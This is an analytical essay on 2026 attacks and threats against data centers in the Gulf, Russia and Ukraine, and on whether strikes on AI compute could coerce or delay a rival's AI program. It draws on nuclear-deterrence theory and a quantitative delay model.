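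In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a large AI data center under construction near Abu Dhabi whose American partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. The video included a map captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." In Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), two people familiar with the matter confirmed the site's location, which wasn't publicly known. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed and which Iran had attacked during the war.

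A ceasefire in April and a memorandum of understanding in June failed to end the war. In mid-October Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, warned that if the fighting resumed, Iran would target data centers and the undersea cables that connect them. *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), published by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, presented this as a threat to billions of dollars of investment and to the whole region's internet connections.

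Rezaei repeated the threat in a CNN interview that became public on 30 November. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet." He said Iran could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" and that no American family's wealth would escape. He threatened to target American companies' unfinished data centers if Washington resumed military action, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*. TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026) adds that Iran said it had drawn up a list of American economic targets in the region.

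Rezaei's condition was vague, because military action had never fully stopped. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported in early December that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though much less intensely than in the spring. The United States was also blockading Iran's ports. Rezaei presumably meant a new large-scale campaign, but American officials had to guess how large. As with MAIM, this vagueness might make an opponent more cautious, but it might also let the opponent continue small strikes and assume they don't count.

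### How companies, insurers and the UAE adapted

The UAE had planned a single 10-square-mile, 5-gigawatt AI campus, with Stargate UAE as its first phase. Reuters' sources say the UAE will now probably spread the later phases over several sites. Officials are considering underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as military files. The new design includes missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment and probably blast-resistant concrete. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going as planned and that it continuously reviews the details. Reuters couldn't find out how close the new plan was to approval or how it would affect costs and timing.

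The first gigawatt, a $30 billion project, is expected to go ahead near Abu Dhabi with some added protection. If the UAE split the other four gigawatts evenly among eight sites (an invented number), it would lose half a gigawatt if an attack destroyed one of them. Mazarr recommends roughly this kind of dispersal to the United States. Dispersal is the opposite of a concession because it makes the next attack less useful to Iran.

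Companies haven't left the Gulf either. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports a claim made at a forum in June that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the region. People at such events have an interest in sounding confident, but Amazon's decision to rebuild supports the claim.

Insurers have reacted more sharply. CNN reports that the cost of insuring data centers is rising steeply and that some insurers won't cover certain risks. A broker at Marsh said some clients were reconsidering whether to build. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin doubts that any cloud company can honestly promise its Gulf customers that the disruption won't happen again. He expects the region to remain risky even after the war.

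Iran may therefore succeed in making the Gulf a more expensive place to build AI. That would hurt the UAE, which wants AI to replace some of its income from oil. Raising costs would be coercion only if someone met Iran's demands in order to stop the losses.

### Whether Washington gave way

Iran wanted the United States to stop attacking it, and the attacks on data centers failed to achieve this at least twice. American officials knew that Iran had hit Amazon's sites in March and April, but they resumed air strikes on 26 June. They also knew that Iran had threatened Stargate, but they bombed Iran night after night in July. The prospect of losing more data centers wasn't enough to stop them, even combined with the missile attacks and the disruption of shipping.

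The autumn is harder to interpret. Washington didn't begin another large campaign between Rezaei's October warning and 6 December, but it was also negotiating. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported on 9 November that President Trump had given his clearest sign yet of hope for diplomacy. This was three weeks before the CNN interview, so the interview can't have caused it. The October warning might have contributed, but Washington had other reasons to talk, such as American casualties and the oil that wasn't getting through the Strait of Hormuz.

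American demands don't seem to have softened. Vice President JD Vance was seeking a new ceasefire and a return to nuclear talks, according to Open Magazine's *US-Iran Talks Continue as JD Vance Pushes for a New Ceasefire* (2026), while Washington offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program. By early December the talks had stalled and the blockade continued. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense." Rezaei's threat was about American strikes, so Trump may have thought Israeli strikes wouldn't trigger it, or he may not have been thinking about data centers at all.

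The six days after the interview are also far too short to test whether the threat worked. Suppose the chance of a major American attack in any given week was 5% without the threat, and a successful threat would halve it. The chance of a quiet week would then be 95% if the threat was useless and 97.5% if it worked. After a quiet week, someone who had been 50% confident that the threat worked should be only about 51% confident.

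### Economic pain without a nuclear risk

Rezaei was threatening punishment rather than denial, since destroying half-built data centers in Abu Dhabi wouldn't stop American aircraft from bombing Iran. Iran also has no nuclear weapons that it might end up using if a confrontation got out of hand. The harm would fall first on third parties: the companies that own the sites, the Gulf governments that invited them and the people who use their services. The American government would come under pressure only if investors and voters blamed it for their losses.

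The data centers are worth too little for their destruction alone to cause the crisis Rezaei described. Losing the whole first phase of Stargate UAE would cost $30 billion, about 14% of what Amazon alone plans to spend this year. The $2 trillion "digital footprint" in Press TV's headline seems to come from investment that Gulf states have pledged, much of which has not yet become physical assets that a drone could hit. Most of the damage would have to come from panic in financial markets after an attack.

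As a hypothetical example, suppose that a round of strikes on Iran is worth 10 to the American government, and that there is a 60% chance Iran replies by destroying a data center, which costs Washington 2. The strikes are still worth 8.8. If the attack might also cause a financial panic that costs 200, the strikes stop being worthwhile once the overall chance of a panic exceeds 4.4%. Anyone who considers a panic that likely has reason to take Rezaei seriously. But companies continued to invest in AI after the attacks of March and July damaged or destroyed data centers, which gives little reason to think a panic is that likely.

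A market panic would somewhat resemble the disaster Schelling describes, because neither Rezaei nor Trump could control it once it began. But Schelling's disaster threatens both sides, and an American stock market crash would hurt Iran much less than it would hurt the United States. Iran has more reason to fear the bombing that would follow its attack, which would be a deliberate American choice.

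### The four questions applied to the Gulf

The war has produced unintended events. On 4 December an American F-16 went down over the Strait of Hormuz, and Central Command later blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The pilot survived. If the Americans had blamed Iran and retaliated heavily before they learned the cause, the mistake could have led to more fighting. Such accidents could lead to a larger conventional war, which both governments have reason to fear, but that war would be much more dangerous to Iran than to the United States. This accident happened during fighting over shipping, so the danger didn't come from attacks on data centers.

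Compliance wouldn't reliably end the danger either. The Guards have cited military use of the cloud, assassinations and the bombing of a power plant to justify their attacks, so it is hard to know what would satisfy them. Amazon couldn't comply, because it doesn't decide whether the United States bombs Iran. The UAE could perhaps lobby Washington for peace or ask American forces to leave, but their departure would leave it without American protection while Iran's missiles were still in range. Washington could comply with Rezaei's demand by not launching a new campaign, which is easier than dismantling something, but it had other quarrels with Iran that could start the fighting again.

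The months between the April strike on Bahrain and the one in July gave Amazon time to move its customers and the UAE time to reconsider its plans. Each attack therefore threatened less than the one before, which is the reverse of brinkmanship. A sudden barrage on every American data center in the Gulf might threaten more, and Rezaei seems to want Washington to imagine one. Even then, the United States isn't racing to finish a project in the Gulf before Iran can stop it.

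Iran's strikes did not threaten nuclear forces, since they hit commercial sites in two countries without nuclear weapons. The main complication is that a missile aimed at Stargate could miss and kill American troops at the Al Dhafra base, and Washington has responded much more clearly to attacks on its troops than to attacks on Amazon's property. Even then, the attack would threaten American conventional forces, and the American nuclear arsenal would remain out of Iran's reach.

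### What a nuclear-armed attacker would change

Iran hit several data centers in the Gulf, and no nuclear crisis followed. But a nuclear crisis was unlikely anyway, because only one side had nuclear weapons. The attacks are therefore weak evidence that governments treat data centers as ordinary property, or that striking them carries little danger.

If China attacked the same Amazon sites, Washington and Beijing would each have to consider the other's nuclear weapons before every response. The events of 2026 in the Gulf can't show whether this would make both governments more careful than Washington was with Iran, or give a small attack a coercive effect that Iran's attacks never had.

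The location of the data centers matters too. An attack on one in Virginia would hit American soil and might interrupt military work that American rules keep out of the Gulf. A government might also value a site that trains its most advanced models far more than one that runs banking apps in Dubai. An attack on such a training site might make its leaders fear that the attacker was trying to defeat their country, which few Americans could have thought about the drones over the Emirates.

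## Russian and Ukrainian attacks on each other's data centers

Iran's attacks in the Gulf did not show how a nuclear-armed government would respond to losing data centers on its own soil. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit five data centers in Russia, including three that held the supercomputers of Yandex, the country's largest technology company. Russia replied with conventional weapons, although it has thousands of nuclear warheads and had broadened its published conditions for using them in 2024.

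### Russia began with Kyiv

Both countries had spent the summer attacking new kinds of economic targets. Ukraine attacked 21 warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries between 18 July and 5 August, according to Rudnik (2026), *Ukrainian attacks pose a growing problem for the Russian economy*. At least nine people died, and the company lost about a quarter of its warehouse space. On 30 August Russia's defense ministry said it was preparing massive strikes on Ukraine's energy system. Putin then gave the order himself and linked it to Ukraine's attacks on Russian refineries, according to IntelliNews.

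Russia stepped up attacks on data centers from mid-September. On September 25 it damaged a Kyiv office building housing a data center of the telecom company Datagroup, which kept its services running from backup sites. The next day it hit a Cosmonova data center, which had to shut down, and several television channels went off the air. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* reports that 100,000 households lost their connections and that the September 25 attack on Kyiv killed at least three people and injured seven. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, later said that Russia had damaged about ten data centers in Kyiv that month, according to Hanna Pervak of Radio Svoboda.

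Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that Russia's defense ministry justified the strikes by saying the data centers processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces, and that it joked online about a "mandatory" digital detox. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought the strikes had a broader purpose, because the Kremlin was doing badly on the battlefield and looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms," according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure*. Both explanations may be right, since the same data center can carry army traffic and television.

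### Eleven days in October

Ukraine responded on 8 October. The dates below come from *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

| Date | Site | Owner | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo, southeast of Moscow | Yandex | Fire, and a complete halt to operations |
| 9 October | Kaluga, southwest of Moscow | Yandex | Part of the site disabled |
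| 11 October | Vladimir, east of Moscow | Yandex | Site taken offline |
| 14 October | Balakovo, on the Volga | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank | Damage to a building under construction |
| 18 October | St. Petersburg | VKontakte, a social network | Few details from the company |

Yandex had rehearsed losing one data center, but not three in four days. The strikes caused lasting disruption to banking, ride-hailing, online shopping and AI chatbots, and some courts reportedly had to postpone hearings. Most services were back by November. The sites held about 11% of Russia's data center capacity, and full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex recovered about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest.

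The attacks on data centers killed few people. Yandex reported no injuries at Sasovo. The attack on Balakovo killed one person and damaged several apartment buildings, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). The summer's attacks on warehouses had killed more people.

The harm to Russian AI is harder to measure, because neither Yandex nor Sberbank has said whether the attacks damaged any supercomputers. Yandex's machines used Nvidia A100 chips, a 2020 model that sanctions make difficult to replace. The unfinished Sberbank site was due to house Russia's largest supercomputer from 2027. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet-freedom group, told the Associated Press that the attacks left Russia far behind in AI.

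But Russia was already behind in AI. Sberbank estimates that Russian models trail the leaders by up to nine months, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate of as much as three to five years. The longer estimate seems more believable, because Sberbank sells one of the models in question and Yandex's best computer ranks only 101st in the world.

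Reuters described Ukraine's attacks as apparently aimed at Russia's AI ambitions. President Zelensky said Ukraine was responding in kind, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026). Ukraine hit the sites with the supercomputers, but that doesn't establish that AI was the target. Kaluga was also Yandex's largest data center and Balakovo the largest in Russia, so an attacker who only wanted to cause disruption might have picked them too.

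### What Moscow said and did

Putin waited a week before acknowledging the attacks in public. On 14 October he held an unannounced meeting on "information security" that included the head of Sberbank, but the Kremlin said the meeting was unrelated to the attacks. The next day he told a business forum, "They started it. They shouldn't have started it." The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) reports that he described Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy system and data centers as a response. Russia had attacked data centers first, although Putin may have been referring to Ukraine's whole campaign against the Russian economy.

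His warning about "consequences" therefore meant more of what Russia was already doing. He made no nuclear threat in the remarks The Moscow Times quotes. Russia's digital ministry was also discussing how to protect data centers with the military, and an August decree let the state take over the running of poorly protected facilities. A military blogger praised Sberbank because its services, unlike Yandex's, kept working after the attack, but Sberbank's building was unfinished, so the attack could disrupt few services.

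Russia's main threat to Ukraine's backers dated from November 2024. After Ukraine fired American and British missiles into Russia, Putin said that Russia was entitled to attack military sites in countries that allowed such use of their weapons. The data center attacks gave him less basis for repeating the threat, because the drones at Kaluga were FP-1s made by a Ukrainian company, Fire Point, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). Russia may also have been reluctant to quarrel with the United States, because President Trump had agreed that month to import Russian diesel.

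### What Russia's nuclear doctrine covers

Putin approved the current doctrine, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence*, on 19 November 2024. The 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack when "the very existence of the state" was in danger. The new one requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. The table compares the new doctrine's conditions for nuclear use with the data center attacks and with Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian bombers.

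| Condition in the 2024 doctrine | Data centers, October 2026 | Bombers, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies | No | No |
| An enemy's use of nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction | No | No |
| Enemy action against critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response | No public sign of it | Arguably in part |
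| Conventional aggression that critically threatens sovereignty or territorial integrity | Hard to argue | Hard to argue |
| Reliable information that aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off en masse and crossed the border | Possibly, if the raid was large enough | No, because the drones took off inside Russia |

The condition about critical sites would cover a data center only if losing it interfered with Russia's ability to launch its nuclear weapons, and nothing suggests that Yandex's taxi and email servers had such a role. A site that carried messages for the missile forces might qualify, but an attacker might not know that the site carried them.

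"Sovereignty" is a vaguer term. Putin has called for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, so a Russian official could in principle describe an attack on it as an attack on sovereignty. But the threat has to be critical, and a loss from which most services recovered within weeks would be hard to call critical. A country that believed its AI program was about to make it dominant, or protect it from someone else's dominance, could make the argument more seriously.

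Russia's nuclear doctrine allows the president to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions but doesn't require him to. One of those conditions concerns drones crossing the border. WHMI, an American radio station, carried a report of more than 400 Ukrainian drones near Moscow in a single attack. Read literally, the condition might cover an attack like that, but Russia still didn't use nuclear weapons.

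The doctrine also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both, which is a warning to the United States, Britain and France. One of its principles is to keep an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use. This uncertainty is about what Putin will decide, which Schelling considered a weaker threat than events that nobody controls.

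The likeliest source of an uncontrolled event in October was the civilian nuclear power plant near the Sberbank site at Balakovo, which supplies the site's electricity. Russia's nuclear doctrine lists attacks on hazardous facilities that could cause an environmental disaster among the dangers its nuclear forces are meant to deter, but doesn't make such attacks a condition for nuclear use. Reuters found no reports of damage to the plant. A small drone probably couldn't have broken through a reactor's containment building, but it might have cut power lines, and each government would have had to decide quickly whether the other had acted deliberately.

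### The attack on the bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russia's nuclear forces much more directly. It had smuggled small drones into Russia inside wooden cabins on trucks, which were parked near air bases. The cabin roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones took off, some of them more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. They hit bombers that fired conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities but were also built to carry nuclear ones. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and perhaps ten of those destroyed.

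Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy for Ukraine, said that attacking part of a rival's nuclear forces raises the risk because nobody knows what the other side will do. Putin told Trump on 4 June that he would have to respond. Two days later Russia launched more than 400 drones and more than 40 missiles at Kyiv and other cities, and its defense ministry called this a response to Ukrainian terrorism. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators had met in Istanbul on 2 June, as planned, and agreed to exchange prisoners.

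Russia therefore responded to losing nuclear-capable bombers much as it later responded to losing data centers, with large conventional attacks of a kind it was already making. Ukraine seems to have learned from this, and it kept striking targets linked to Russia's nuclear forces. In 2026 the SBU flew drones about 800 kilometers to Engels air base and destroyed another strategic bomber, according to the service's own account, *Tankers, strategic bomber, oil depots and military facilities*. On the day of the Kaluga strike, Ukraine also reported hitting a research institute for missile launch complexes, a center that disposes of intercontinental missiles, and a plant that makes fuel components for the nuclear-capable Kh-55 cruise missile. Of the targets Ukraine reported hitting that day, the data center probably had the least to do with Russia's nuclear forces.

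Ukraine's attack on Russia's bombers is better evidence than the attacks on data centers that such exchanges can stay limited, because it gave Russia a more obvious reason to fear for its nuclear deterrent. But the attack left Russia's land-based missiles and submarines intact, so Russia could still have destroyed any enemy. A larger attack, or one on the warning radars and command posts that all its nuclear forces depend on, might have led Russia to escalate.

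### Neither side gave way

Russia's attacks in September didn't make Ukraine concede anything. If they were meant to cut military communications, they may have worked for a while. Ukraine had already moved critical data to servers in allied European countries, which limited the damage. Russian rules require companies to store their data in Russia, so Russia had more to lose if both sides attacked data centers.

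This makes it odd that Russia wasn't deterred. It knew from the attacks on refineries and warehouses that Ukrainian drones could reach large buildings deep inside the country. Perhaps Moscow expected Ukraine to attack its data centers sooner or later anyway, so holding back would have gained it nothing. Or perhaps it overestimated its air defenses. Nick Reiners of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that Russia has too few air defenses for such a big country.

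Ukraine's reply didn't force Russia to back down either. Euronews' *Russian drone strikes hit Ukraine's energy, rail and civilian infrastructure, causing deaths* (2026) reports that Russia was still attacking energy and rail sites in late November. If Russia attacked fewer data centers after October, it may have feared Ukraine's drones, or it may have already hit the easiest targets. Even before October, Ksenia Svetlova of the London institute Chatham House doubted that attacks on fuel and warehouses alone would change Putin's approach to the war.

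The only announced restraint concerned energy. On 11 October Trump declared an "energy ceasefire" that he said both countries had agreed to. A senior Ukrainian official said Kyiv had no information about such a deal, according to Meduza's *Trump again says Russia and Ukraine agreed to an energy ceasefire* (2026), and AsiaOne's *Trump says Russia and Ukraine agree to an 'energy ceasefire'* (2026) reports that Ukraine was still describing Russian attacks on energy sites afterwards. Trump had been complaining about the effect of refinery attacks on oil prices, so the ceasefire probably had little to do with data centers.

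Customers were already using nearly 90% of Russia's cloud capacity, and in November some Russian companies responded to the strikes by looking for space abroad, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026). To do this, they may need the government to relax its data storage rules. Like the plan to spread Stargate UAE across several sites, moving data abroad would make another attack less damaging.

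### Why this war is an easy case for restraint

Mueller's view that many attacks on AI would carry little nuclear risk looks stronger after October. Russia, a nuclear-armed state, lost about a tenth of its data center capacity and responded with more drones. Its government also seemed to control the pace of its attacks. A month earlier, Putin had spared Kyiv for three days while American envoys visited, and his forces attacked the city within hours after they left. IntelliNews' *Missile War Monitor* took this as evidence that the pace was a matter of policy.

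Schelling's warning about Russian roulette applies to the five attacks that drew no nuclear response. They are decent evidence that the risk of nuclear escalation isn't very high, but they do almost nothing to rule out a low risk. They also weren't independent tests, because the same few people in Moscow decided how to respond to all of them.

The war had also been going on for more than four years, and by then each side was used to attacks on its cities and industry. Destroying a data center in peacetime would be a much greater shock. But armies already at war have more chances to make a fatal mistake, and it isn't clear which of these effects was larger.

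Russian and Ukrainian attacks on each other's data centers were a poor means of coercion, because most of the nuclear danger came from the war itself and would have remained if the attacks had stopped.

Russia also had less at stake in AI than a leader in the field would. Its companies were using old chips and trailing developers in other countries. Losing Yandex's supercomputers might delay a Russian chatbot, but Russia had no realistic chance of building superintelligence first anyway, and Ukraine wasn't about to build it either. A government close to building superintelligence might have reacted very differently.

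Ukraine's lack of nuclear weapons matters most for Schelling's mechanism. Only Russia could have escalated to nuclear weapons, and Ukraine would have been the first victim, so the danger fell mainly on Ukraine. If that danger had coerced anyone, it should have stopped Ukraine from attacking, but it didn't. Russia had less to fear, though using nuclear weapons might have brought the United States into the war or led China to withdraw its support. Russian commanders also had no reason to think that the drones over Sasovo, or even those over the bomber bases, were clearing the way for a Ukrainian nuclear strike. If the attacker had had nuclear missiles, they would have had to consider that possibility within minutes.

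## How much computing power a strike would have to destroy

A government trying to stop a rival's leading AI program would have to disable far more computing power than Ukraine did in Russia, and then keep the rival from replacing it. A quantitative model from July 2026 estimates how long strikes of different sizes would delay the United States or China.

### From a capability to a delay

The model starts by setting the amount of effective compute needed to build the AI system that the attacker wants to prevent. Effective compute combines the amount of hardware with the quality of the algorithms that run on it. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with half the calculations, every chip provides twice as much effective compute.

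One target is superintelligence, and the other is an earlier milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Both targets come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains how the group sets a similar target for a simpler milestone, the automation of coding. The group estimates how much AI already speeds up software engineers at the leading companies and extrapolates the trend until it reaches the speed-up that full automation would give.

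The model then projects each country's hardware from a forecast of global growth. China's share of the world's AI compute falls from about 14% to 9% by the date of the strike, because the model assumes tighter controls on its access to chips. The estimates of algorithmic progress come from the group's model of software progress. More compute also leads to better algorithms, since researchers need chips to test their ideas.

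Finally, a strike removes some of the hardware, and the delay is the extra time the country needs to reach the target. The scenarios differ in how much compute the strike destroys, whether it also reduces the future supply of chips, whether it happens once or continues, and whether the government responds by giving the surviving compute to one lab.

### Why losing 90% isn't enough

In the model, destroying even 90% of a country's existing compute has little effect on the date, because so much new compute keeps arriving. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and is on track to double its total every year, and a strike destroys 90 units. If new chips still arrive on schedule, the country adds 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. After one year it has 110 units, more than it had before the attack. After three years it has 710, compared with 800 without the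 attack.

Reducing the future supply of chips causes a longer delay, but mostly if it happens early, because a rival has probably installed most of the hardware it needs by the time it has visibly powerful models. An attacker would therefore gain the most by striking before it had much evidence that a strike was necessary.

The largest campaign in the model combines the two kinds of attack and then destroys 90% of new compute every month. In the example, a country that kept only a tenth of its planned compute would have 10 units at first, 20 after a year and 40 after two. Its total would still double every year, so it would get back to 100 in about 3.3 years, and better algorithms would make each chip more useful in the meantime.

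None of the modeled strikes delays superintelligence by more than three years if the attack comes in the last year of development. The rule of thumb in the same analysis is that extensive attacks cause a delay of one to five years.

A cruder estimate gives a similar figure. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has ten times as much compute as China, and that this gives it a lead of one or two years. A country that lost 90% of its compute and couldn't replace it might fall behind its own schedule by a similar amount. This isn't strong confirmation, because a lagging country can copy the leader's advances, while a leader has nobody to copy.

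Even these limited delays would require attacks on several dozen targets, by what the author considers a conservative count.

### Giving one lab what is left

A government could recover some of the loss by reallocating the compute that survived. In the model, the government takes 90% of what remains, gives it to the leading lab and has the lab use all of it for AI research. This nearly cancels the effect of the one-time attack on both existing compute and future supply. After some smaller attacks, the leading lab could end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

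This result is possible because AI companies split a country's compute between them and use much of it to serve customers. If the leading lab has 25 of the country's 100 units and, as the model assumes, initially spends 37% of its compute on customers, it has about 16 units left for research. If a strike then destroys 80 units and the government gives the lab 90% of the other 20 for research, the lab has 18 units, slightly more than it used for research before the strike.

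This would hurt other companies and their customers, including businesses that had come to depend on AI. A government might accept that more easily in a war than in a dispute it still hoped to settle. The comparison also understates the defender's loss if the defender would have centralized its compute anyway. The author thinks it might, because the fears that lead one government to attack also lead the other to take control of its labs. A defender that already planned to centralize would lose the full 80% in the attack.

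### Would the country keep building?

The most important assumption is that the attacked country pays whatever it takes to keep construction on schedule. Under that assumption, the country in the first example returned to 100 units after about 11 months. Recovery would take about 18 months if the attack frightened investors into halving construction, and the country would stay at 10 units if construction stopped.

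An attack might well discourage private construction, as the author expects. Insurers raised their prices sharply after Iran's strikes in the Gulf. Construction was slow even in peacetime. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the time it takes to get a data center running affects its finances more than energy costs or tax incentives do. It estimated that a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. Permits and grid connections cause many of these delays. A government at war could waive the permits, but the electrical equipment would still have to be manufactured.

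On the other hand, most of the recovery in the model comes from data centers the country had already planned, rather than from repairing the destroyed ones. A government that believed its survival depended on AI could also replace the private money. The assumption seems reasonable for a determined government but too generous for an undecided one.

Coercion is an attempt to change that determination. The model assumes that construction continues, so it measures the effect of destruction alone and leaves out any effect of fear on the target's decision. If the target stopped building because it feared a larger war, the delay could last much longer than three years, even after a small strike. The results are therefore evidence against denial by strikes on compute, but they leave open whether Schelling's mechanism could work.

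The software part of the model is harder to judge. It relies on the AI Futures Project's model, which did badly in the autumn. The group estimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in November 2026, and even its most aggressive forecast in August had given that result less than a 4% chance. Faster software progress would let the victim reach its target with fewer chips. But Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks a larger supply of compute for experiments probably explains some of the recent acceleration. If so, destroying chips would also slow the discovery of new algorithms, and the delay could be longer than it looks.

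A strike can't destroy an algorithm that researchers already know. *Against racing to AGI* calls it implausible that deterrence could halt AI progress permanently, because some sources of progress don't depend on large concentrations of chips in particular places. That judgment is easier to trust than any single figure in the model.

### A strike small enough to be safe

An attacker could destroy one or two data centers, describe the strike as limited, and immediately offer to negotiate. Such a strike would set the project back very little, so it could make the rival stop only if the rival feared what might come next.

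The invented payoffs from earlier can illustrate how the size of a strike affects both sides. The target gains 10 if its project succeeds, loses 40 if it fails or gives way, and loses 90 in a nuclear war. Suppose the attacker loses 40 if the project succeeds, nothing if it fails, and 90 in a war. Suppose also that the project is certain to succeed without an attack. The last column gives the highest risk of war the attacker would accept for the damage alone.

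| Chance that the project still succeeds | Highest risk the target would bear | Highest risk the attacker would run |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (small strike) | 49% | 4% |
| 50% | 33% | 29% |
| 10% (near-total denial) | 9% | 42% |

After a small strike, the target would hold out despite an almost even chance of war, while the attacker wouldn't accept a risk above 4%. With a strike that destroyed 50% of the target's computing power, the two limits would be closer, but any risk high enough to make the target yield would still be too high for the attacker. If the strike destroyed nearly all of it, a risk of war between 9% and 42% would make the target yield and still be acceptable to the attacker. An attacker that expected its rival to give in would accept more risk than the table allows, so a government confident that its rival was bluffing might still find a small strike attractive.

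A larger campaign also creates more danger. If each strike carried an independent 1% risk of starting a nuclear war, forty strikes would carry a risk of about 33%. In the table, forty strikes would coerce the target government if they left its project a 10% chance of success. If they left it a 50% chance, this risk would only just reach the target's limit and would exceed the attacker's. The risks wouldn't be independent, though, because a government losing its fortieth data center would be responding to the whole campaign and might have decided much earlier that it was in a major war.

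The figures depend on how much a delay would reduce the rival's chance of dominance. If three years were enough for the attacker to catch up, or to obtain an agreement with inspections, the campaign might leave the rival little chance. If the rival could still finish, only three years later, its chance of success might remain 80%. The attacker would then accept a risk of at most 14%, far below the 44% the target would accept.

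China would find it hard to catch up by attacking American data centers. The modeler considers a Chinese attack almost infeasible, because China would have to reach more targets with forces less able to operate far from home. If the United States began with ten times China's compute, lost half of it and then destroyed 90% of China's in return, it would end up with fifty times as much as China. Unless China could prevent that retaliation, it would do better to threaten an attack in negotiations than to carry one out.

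According to the author, China would consider such an attack only if it knew that the United States was close to superintelligence, believed that Washington would use it to overpower China, and thought the risk of a world war was low enough to accept. If an attacker thinks the risk is that low, the prospect of war will do little to frighten its rival, unless the rival thinks the risk is higher.

A campaign would also make the delay it caused less useful. The victim would probably move its AI work into protected sites under military control and prioritize defeating its attacker. An attacker that wanted slower, more careful progress toward superintelligence would have given its rival strong reasons to work quickly and in secret.

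### Several dozen targets or several hundred

The July model includes several dozen targets. In February 2026, Mazarr spoke of hundreds when he ruled out such attacks without nuclear weapons. The two counts are compatible because one site can consist of several buildings that an attacker would have to hit separately. For example, forty sites with five buildings each would make 200 targets.

His claim is more convincing for China than for the United States, because China is less able to strike far from home. If it holds for both countries, any attack they could credibly threaten would be too small to stop an AI project, and a large enough attack would require nuclear weapons. A government that used nuclear weapons to slow an AI project would be starting the disaster itself, whereas Schelling's threat is supposed only to create a risk of it.

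Mazarr would rather make such attacks pointless. His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, includes exchanging promises of restraint, protecting AI infrastructure better, watching the other country's progress closely, investing enough never to fall decisively behind, and making society as a whole harder to disrupt. He admits that the promises alone wouldn't be enough, because the two governments don't trust each other.

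The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller proposed at RAND in April 2026, would combine a more resilient AI industry with defenses against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They prioritize avoiding strategic disaster however AI develops and keeping as many options open as possible for later leaders. They don't promise that the United States would win the race or that the race would slow down. A government that followed this strategy would have less reason to strike first, because it could tolerate being second for a while.

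Resilience would make strikes on compute less useful for denial. If dispersal raised the number of sites an attacker had to destroy from forty to eighty, the risk of war in the earlier example would rise from 33% to about 55%, which is more than the attacker would accept in any row of the table. A rational attacker would give up on denial, but a desperate one that went ahead would create a greater risk of war than before.

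Resilience also takes years to build. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for at least $500 billion in additional spending on AI compute by 2030, and $2 billion on physical and cyber defenses. The defenses would cost only 0.4% as much as the compute, but if the shortest AI timelines are right, a program that ends in 2030 would finish after the period it was meant to protect.

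### A race that may be over in months

In November 2026 those forecasts moved much earlier. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The forecasters now give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

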